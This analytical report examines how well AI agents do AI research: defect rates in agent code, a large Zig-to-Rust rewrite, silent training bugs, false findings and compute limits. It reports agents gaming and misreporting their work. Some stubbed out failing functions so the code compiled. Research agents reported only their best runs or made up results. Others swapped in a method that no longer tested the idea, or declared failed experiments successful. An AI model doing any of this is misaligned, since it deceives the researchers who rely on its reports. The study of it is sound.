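Several studies have followed agents' code on public projects after the merge, and their results differ on whether it is worse than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects undid 11.5% of human pull requests and 10.5% of Claude Code's within 90 days. The sample included only 267 pull requests from Claude Code, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The study also found "security smells", which are code patterns that often accompany vulnerabilities, in 2.9% of pull requests across all five agents, below the human rate, but in 9.5% of Claude Code's, above the human rate.

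*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed 182 projects and found that agents' code didn't need more maintenance overall, but more of the maintenance went into fixing faults, and the code introduced more security weaknesses. The extra burden was larger in projects that merged more code without review. Merging without review may be common, since *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review.

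Other studies measure how long lines of code last before someone changes them. One found that lines written by humans last longer than those of every agent it covered, while another found that people change some agents' code less often than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists design choices that could affect the result, such as how long a study follows the code and whether it compares code only within the same project. Survival is also a doubtful measure of quality, because people leave code alone when it works or when nobody uses it.

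In the net-gain sum, the extra chance of a defect in merged code seems to be small if a defect means a fault bad enough that people undo the change. It looks larger if smaller faults that people fix later also count. Neither result is much help in estimating how much work each repair takes, which depends on how quickly someone notices the fault.

### What a good test suite makes possible

Users of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had been encountering crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, a programming language that rules out many such errors. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. After 11 days he merged the result, which added more than a million lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and he estimates that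 three engineers would have needed about a year to do it.

Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. He says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026) found in his own copy of Claude Code the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet had a full release, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using it.

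No one could have read a million new lines carefully in 11 days. Sumner read some of the code and had other copies of Claude review every change, but he could also rely on Bun's existing tests. These make over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run on both the old program and the new one. In the first full runs on his test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing. He merged the code only after every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

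The tests also made it harder for agents to take shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. An empty function compiles, but it fails any test that needs it to do something.

A test suite like this reduces the time people spend checking each change and the number of defects that get through, so agents can take on a job far too large for human review. But Bun's developers had already written the tests, and the $165,000 doesn't include the cost of writing them. A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

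The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked before the rewrite broke afterwards. In one case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 in the code that stores long file names. The program compiled and passed its tests, but it could now hold only 270,272 names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects needed more. Users found this fault because the program crashed.

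### Why research code is harder to trust

Research code often fails without crashing. A training script with a bug can run to the end and report a score that looks reasonable.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and fix a training bug that raises no error. In one task, the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model's weights, keeps using out-of-date information. In another, a pass through the training data skips one of the batches. A third uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network. Training such a model usually includes a penalty for overusing some of those parts, but here the program leaves the penalty out of the total it reports, which makes the total look lower, and so better, than it should.

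The team in the earlier example is testing whether worked solutions improve a model's mathematics. If a bug skips some of the data for one of the team's two small models, that model may score a point lower. The team could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the worked solutions, or miss a real effect that the bug cancelled out.

Some of these bugs are visible only to people who know what the code is for. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), one researcher's account of building experiments with Claude Code, includes a debrief in which Claude Code attributes several bugs to a data format convention that the design implied but nobody had written down. The code followed the instructions literally, so a reviewer checking it against them could have approved it. This is a single anecdote, and the model was diagnosing its own work, but the same thing could happen wherever a researcher leaves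 something unsaid because it seems obvious.

A silent bug also takes a lot of time to put right. In the earlier example, a defect took ten hours to repair, and the team broke even when two in ten of the agent's changes contained one. Suppose instead that a bug takes 100 hours, because the team has to rerun experiments and undo the decisions it based on them. With the same invented figures for writing and checking, the team breaks even when one change in fifty contains a bug. Code that is reliable enough to save time on an internal website could therefore lose the team time in a training script.

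Some research code comes with a good test. For example, Anthropic's exercise in speeding up the training of a small model includes correctness checks. The average speed-up in that exercise rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a speed-up for real training, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

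A team runs an experiment to find a number that nobody knows yet, so no test can check the final score against the right answer. The team can still test parts of the experiment, for example by confirming that every batch reaches the model or that the code reproduces an older result. These tests are useful, but somebody has to think of them, and when agents write experiments faster, people have less time to think of tests for each experiment.

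## Experiment validity, or whether a result is true and carries over

An experiment's result is valid if the experiment ran as described, the effect is real, and the effect holds at the scale that matters, usually that of a much larger model. Code that runs without errors doesn't guarantee any of these.

The team testing whether worked solutions make a model better at mathematics has trained two small models, and the one given worked solutions scores two points higher. If the script trained that model for longer by mistake, the experiment didn't test what the team thinks it tested. If the script was right, the difference may still be luck, because training the same model twice from different random starting values gives slightly different scores. It may also come from leakage, meaning that some of the test questions were among the worked solutions. Even a real effect may apply only to small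 models, since a large one may have learned the same methods from the rest of its training data.

A careful reviewer could find the longer training run in the code. But the team can only detect luck or the effect of model size by running more experiments, because neither is a fault in the code.

### How cheap experiments produce false findings

When agents make experiments easier to set up, a team can test more ideas, including unpromising ones. As an invented example, suppose it tests 1,000 ideas, of which 2% are good, and the tests pass 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones.

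true successes = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16

false successes = 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 49

The team now has 65 findings, and only about a quarter of them are true. Bad ideas outnumber good ones almost 50 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces more false findings than true ones. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this argument famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Papers on research agents now cite it, including *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026).

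If the team repeats each success once and keeps only those that pass again, it is left with about 13 true findings and 2 or 3 false ones, so about 84% are true. The repeats add only 65 runs to the original 1,000, but the team loses about three good ideas that fail the second time.

That is well worth doing if luck caused all the false successes. But repeating an experiment with new random starting values doesn't catch a bug or a leak, because the second run uses the same code and data. If such faults caused 20 of the 49 false successes, only 37% of the findings that passed twice would be true. Writing new code and collecting new test questions would catch more of these faults, but it takes longer.

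Repeats also use more compute if the team runs them on larger models to check whether an effect still holds. If each larger run takes ten times the compute, the 65 repeats would use as much as 650 of the original experiments. If the small run takes a day and the larger one takes a week, the team waits eight days instead of one before it can safely build on a finding. It could skip the repeats and move faster at first, but three quarters of the changes it adopted would be useless or harmful, and later experiments would build on them.

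The calculation also assumes that the team knows how many times the agent ran each test. If an agent runs every experiment five times and reports only the best result, a bad idea's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 23%. The team would then have about 222 false successes, and even if all 20 good ideas passed, only 8% of its findings would be true.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. They found that both agents ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, and that both made up results when experiments didn't go as expected. Shah said that discovering this took "a lot of sleuthing". Both agents date from 2025, so the finding doesn't show how often current agents do the same. Shah's team wants research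 agents to log everything they try, including what fails, which would let readers take the number of attempts into account.

### From small models to large ones

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an agent experiment on the training of a small language model without supervision. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the model's error in predicting text it didn't see in training has fallen. It keeps the change if so, discards it if not, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026).

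Fortune (2026) reports that in two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers, and it trained 11% faster. He had already tuned the code by hand and was surprised that the agent found so much.

The number of successes isn't strong evidence on its own. Twenty out of 700 is just under 3%, so a test that passed 3% of useless changes would have produced about as many by chance. One change that improved the score was a new random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting values, and we have no reason to expect that to help another model. The 11% is much better evidence, because changes that were only lucky on the first model probably wouldn't speed up a second one. However, it measures the 20 changes together, so some of them may do nothing. The second model was also small, with a target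 of matching GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The five-minute limit may favour changes that don't help in longer runs. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes another session, in which the largest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, but this may not help in a run that lasts weeks. The agent also tunes the code to one chip, so its results may not carry over to another.

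The code in autoresearch is a simplified version of nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models. Nanochat's public leaderboard accepts a faster training method only if it is principled enough to work for models of different depths. This guards against tuning to one size, although every model in the project is tiny compared with those at leading AI companies.

Results from small models can carry over to much larger ones. METR (2026) considers the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, to be an interesting source of evidence on how much agents can accelerate AI R&D. In October 2024, a new optimiser called Muon cut the competition's record time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train large models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But people invented Muon, and the improvements credited to AI systems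 by early 2026 were only around 1% each.

Other results don't carry over so well. Anthropic says that a method its agents found in an AI safety experiment "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models. Conversely, some improvements help more at large scale, and a team that tests only small models may reject them.

The usual precaution is to test an idea at several model sizes and look at the trend. Suppose a change saves 4% of training time for the smallest model, 2% for one that needs ten times the compute, and 1% for one that needs a hundred times. The team should then expect it to save very little in a full-size model. But the three tests together use 111 times as much compute as the smallest one alone, so a team can't run all three for every idea.

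### Agents that run a whole project

The agent in autoresearch had one number to improve. In most research, somebody also has to decide what to measure and what would count as an answer.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents take a machine learning idea to a finished paper. Three failed. One of the failed attempts was meant to combine a model that predicts how an environment will change with a method for planning ahead in it. When a time limit stopped training after 1% of the steps, the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler and more familiar method, which would no longer have tested the idea. The attempt also used only one random seed, so the agent couldn't have separated a real effect from luck.

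Another attempt failed partly because the plan was to train on a fixed set of recorded data, although the method it built on requires learning by interacting with an environment. Trehan and Chopra also saw agents go ahead with a comparison when the baseline, the existing method being compared against, scored 95% below its established level, so beating it would have meant nothing. Agents often declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, in part because they relied on earlier agents' summaries instead of the raw logs.

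The fourth attempt produced a paper showing that a plausible way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, doesn't work well. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, and it passed the organisers' code audit. Even in this attempt, the agents didn't flag some plainly broken output until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and ran each idea only once or twice.

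In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and gave it far more resources. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance of chips. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if for a leading AI conference.

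The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. People had to fix only one fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. But the graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after tests on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Its grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

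This is the opposite of the error in the 1,000-idea example, where the main problem was bad ideas that passed. If the tests used too little data and passed only 30% of good ideas, the team would find 6 of its 20 good ideas instead of 16. Retesting the ideas that passed wouldn't recover the other 14, because nobody would retest those.

The agents did better at reporting what they had done. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with claims that would have made more attractive papers, but dropped them when the results contradicted them. A helper agent misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it every time. When a late experiment seemed to overturn one paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In these two projects, the experiments seem to have run as described, and their main weakness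 was that they were too limited to support the conclusions.

However, the study covered only two projects, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the same problems appeared, although this agent did find a real dataset. More time might not have helped the original agents, which left more than half of their model budgets unspent. A better model might help, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

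The team also spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong, according to its essay on the study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A company that checked every agent project that thoroughly would lose much of the time it had saved.

### Why research judgement is hard to score

If a program can score progress toward a goal, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever scores best. Autoresearch works this way, but the same process makes easily scored goals prone to reward hacking. The program scores a gain from leaked test answers the same as a gain from better training, and the more changes the agent tries, the more likely it is to come across a flaw like this, even if it isn't looking for one.

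Good research judgement includes choosing a question worth answering and knowing when to give up on an approach. No program can score these choices directly, and it may take months to find out whether they were right. Researchers therefore often use peer review as a substitute, but it is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

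Selecting the best outputs can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that people chose the most promising papers from an automated system before submitting three to a workshop. One scored high enough to get in. That shows the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it does. The system's automated reviewer can't settle how often either, because its balanced accuracy in predicting past conference decisions was 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

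*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) avoids the selection problem by reporting every run of a similar system. A reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. The rerun is a good check on whether the experiment ran as described, but it can't establish that the question was worth asking. All five final runs produced a paper whose results could be recomputed, and outside AI reviewers, who read only the papers, judged them to be at or near workshop level.

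Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a 12-week experiment in which agents published 936 studies on topics that people had broadly set. In a blind comparison of 202 of these papers with recent human ones, two AI judges gave the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). But the experiment also found that running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text, so the high scores may partly reflect how well agents describe their experiments.

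The human papers scored slightly higher for novelty than the agents' papers, at 7.45 against 7.05. But Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Left to themselves, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* quotes a participant at another event who similarly found papers there technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

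The best evidence that models are getting better at this kind of judgement is Anthropic's comparison of next steps, described earlier, in which Claude Mythos Preview reached 64%. The comparison used sessions of real work on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a series of such decisions, so a model that makes them well is closer to running an investigation alone.

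The 64% comes from only 129 moments, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. More importantly, when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If that also holds for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to take wrong turns in over two thirds of their decisions for it to beat them more than half the time.

The judge could also see how the session turned out after the researcher's choice, but nobody tried the model's suggestion. Some suggestions that looked better might have failed for reasons that only an experiment would reveal. Choosing one next step in somebody else's session also doesn't test whether an agent can recognise, days into its own project, that it needs to start again. Kirgis and colleagues' agents never did, even though their own AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts. The agents mostly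 responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

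## Compute budgets, or what experiments and agents cost

Repeating an experiment, or testing an idea at several model sizes, takes computing power. So does running the agents that write the experiments. A company's compute budget therefore limits both how many ideas it can test and how many agents it can run.

### Where research compute goes

A model's final training run takes only a small part of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of this paid for the final runs of models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. Most of the rest went to experiments in a broad sense, including trial runs, basic research, generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

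The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so part of it was a projection. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the GPT-4.5 run from the likely size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of renting a chip. Even at the top of all these ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

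Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for two smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

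MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The table also measures spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

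Anthropic's accounts are more recent but less detailed. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

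### One pool of chips

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A chip running a research agent isn't available for an experiment, a training run or a paying customer. Any compute the company uses to monitor its agents comes out of the same pool.

Until recently, research agents took up very little of that pool. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference", models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would leave nearly all the chips available for experiments, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would leave only half.

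Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on inference for research. In their calculations, they assume it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. They take the 100-fold growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers. That is probably right, since OpenAI could have used the chips for something else, but the growth doesn't show how much research the company got in return.

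AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, predicts that a leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for AI researchers' experiments and only 5% to 10% to run the AI researchers themselves. No company has published equivalent figures.

Compute budgets are also growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

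### How far research labour can replace experiments

If agents supply ten times as much research labour but the company has no more chips for experiments, how much more research gets done? Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is research labour from people and agents together, and E is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and it gives the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1 − a).

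Set L, E and R to 1 at the start, and let a be 0.5. If labour rises to 10 and the elasticity is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

R = (0.5 × 10^−1 + 0.5 × 1)^−1 = 1/0.55 = 1.8

Ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the output. With unlimited labour, the first term would shrink to zero, leaving 1/0.5, so output could never more than double. The table gives results for other elasticities. The inputs are illustrative.

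| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output with 10× labour | With 100× | With 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 1.998× | 2× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | none |

The elasticity matters much less if experiment compute is growing too. With ten times the labour and three times the experiment compute, the company's output grows by a factor of 4.6 at an elasticity of 0.5, 5.5 at 1 and 6 at 2. The severe limits in the top row apply to a company whose chip supply has stopped growing, or whose agents are increasing in number far faster than its chips.

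The formula also shows how moving chips from experiments to agents can reduce research output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents do all of a company's research labour and use 10% of its research chips, while experiments use the other 90%. If the company changes the split to 50% each, it has five times the labour and five ninths of the experiment compute. Output more than doubles if the elasticity is 2, but is unchanged if the elasticity is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the best split gives agents 25% of the chips, which raises output by a quarter from its original level. Moving more chips to agents beyond that point reduces output.

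A company that doesn't know its elasticity could therefore run far more agents and gain nothing. Published models offer little help with this choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can do some of the work of staff. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two for the research it wanted, which gives the equation

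ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The estimate of σ, from 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works on larger models. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run at close to full size. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if nothing else could replace those experiments. They estimated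 σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were the correct model, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The first result is also less stable than the second. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute.

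The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. Companies don't publish them, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is most problematic for the second version, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

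Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's spending adds to the doubt, since it implies that most of what the company recorded as training spending in 2024 didn't go to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if it were the same factor everywhere, but it would if the ratio had changed over the decade.

A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. Using agents as the labour would be cheaper. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' answers might be no more reliable than engineers' estimates of their own productivity, but they would at least address how progress depends on labour and compute.

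### Whether compute limits progress early or late

Without a good estimate for AI research, some people have borrowed one from other industries. A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With a at 0.5, progress could reach at most about six times its current speed, even with unlimited researchers of unlimited ability. Epoch AI used this figure to argue that a shortage of compute could soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone.

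Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough note. He objects that estimates like these come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Over that range the curves are hard to tell apart. By the formula above, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2. With a thousand times the labour, output is multiplied by 2 at the lower elasticity and by 266 at the higher one. A small error in fitting the curve to factory data could therefore produce a very large error in a prediction about AI.

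The manufacturing figures also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Davidson's most direct argument starts from a ceiling on how much abundant, excellent researchers could speed up progress. They could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the unpromising ones early and make every part of the training process more efficient. He thinks it implausible that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than thirtyfold. From those ceilings, he infers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Davidson accepts that a sceptic who already believes experiments are the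 main limit could reasonably expect a lower ceiling. He derives the elasticity from an intuition about the ceiling, so it isn't independent evidence.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips doesn't. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

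The near-frontier objection to this argument is that when training becomes twice as efficient, the company will also use the gain to make its largest models better. If its R&D budget was enough for ten full-size runs before, it is still enough for ten afterwards, and researchers now need to know what works on the better models. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about their measure, which doesn't change when algorithms improve because research and training benefit equally.

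Davidson gives two reasons why AI progress may not depend on near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from small ones. Second, he says, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If progress depended on them, he argues, it should have slowed.

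The second answer counts against the extreme view that only near-frontier experiments matter. But staff numbers and total compute rose enormously over the same decade, and could have made up for the loss. In an acceleration driven by software alone, labour would still grow but compute wouldn't. The first answer seems more important, and it depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. Muon's spread from a small-model competition to very large models supports it, but other results haven't carried over.

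Davidson concludes that compute probably won't prevent an acceleration from starting, but could well stop it after software has improved by a few factors of ten. He says that the choice between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference while labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. In the table above, that is true when labour is 10 times the human contribution, where output is 2.8 or 3.2 times the starting level. At 1,000 times, output is 10 or 32 times the starting level, which is a large difference.

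He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Progress would keep accelerating only if the feedback from better models were also strong enough, which an elasticity above 1 wouldn't guarantee.

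### Experiments that have to wait for each other

The production function sets no minimum time for research, so in principle a company with enough agents and chips could do a year's research in an afternoon. In July 2026 the economist Phil Trammell argued in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* that this is unrealistic, because only so much research can happen at once.

Suppose a team plans twelve experiments that take a week each. If the experiments are independent and the team has enough chips, it can finish them all in one week. If each one depends on the result of the one before, they take twelve weeks, however many agents or chips the team adds. A single training run has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each update to the model starts from the result of the previous update. Faster chips would shorten these sequences, but more chips mostly allow more sequences to run at once.

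Coordination is another limit. A million agents are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Agents have some advantages here, because they can share code and logs immediately and new copies don't need years of training. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots.

In Trammell's model, research can use only as much of the available labour and compute as current tools can divide up and coordinate. Better tools raise this limit, but inventing them is also research and takes time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies another possible delay, since training each new generation of models could take months, but it also finds plausible ways around this.

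Nobody has measured how much of AI research has to happen in sequence. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger numbers of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more stops helping. METR made one informal observation while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition that produced Muon. When agents could run experiments in parallel on several machines, with four times as many chips as on one machine, they spent less time waiting and used up their budget for model use about twice as fast.

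### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) challenged an assumption behind most estimates of algorithmic progress, that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. As Cunningham and colleagues report the results, algorithms for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about an eightfold gain for small models and a nearly hundredfold gain for the largest.

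This creates a need for training compute as well as experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's capability is 100 when the quality of its algorithms and its training compute are both 10. If agents improve the algorithms tenfold but training compute stays at 10, capability stays at 100, because the model is too small to benefit. If training compute also rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. If real algorithms behaved roughly like this, much of the past progress that people attribute to clever research would have depended on larger training runs. A company with highly capable agents but a fixed supply of chips would then get less out of them than the historical record suggests.

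Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies expected more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for ones that make the most of small runs. Agents with a fixed supply of chips might look for algorithms that make the most of small runs and find them, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Both explanations fit the historical data, because no leading company has yet had to do research for long with a fixed amount of compute.

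### Falling returns to agent search

Agents can run out of ideas even when they have plenty of chips. METR looked for this effect using a measure it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the expert on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR estimated that a 1% speed-up on the NanoGPT speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training time.

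The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The competition's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of these gains were worth keeping, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

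Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste, because the agents had 32 chips available at all times. The two human contributors were far more frugal, each spending only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the agents' results much either, because their progress had mostly levelled off before the money ran out.

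METR explains the levelling off with an "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent can reach only the lower branches. It picks those apples quickly and cheaply, so it beats a person on a small budget. Once those apples are gone, more time or another copy of the same agent finds very little, while a person can still climb higher. This would explain why a company can't double an agent's gains by running it twice. The model also predicts that an agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, and the record METR started from did include some improvements made by AI.

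The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% speed-up costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The ranking of the two best models is less sensitive to the human cost. The newer models kept finding improvements at budgets where the older ones had found none. The experiment did not test people and agents working together, who might do better than either alone.

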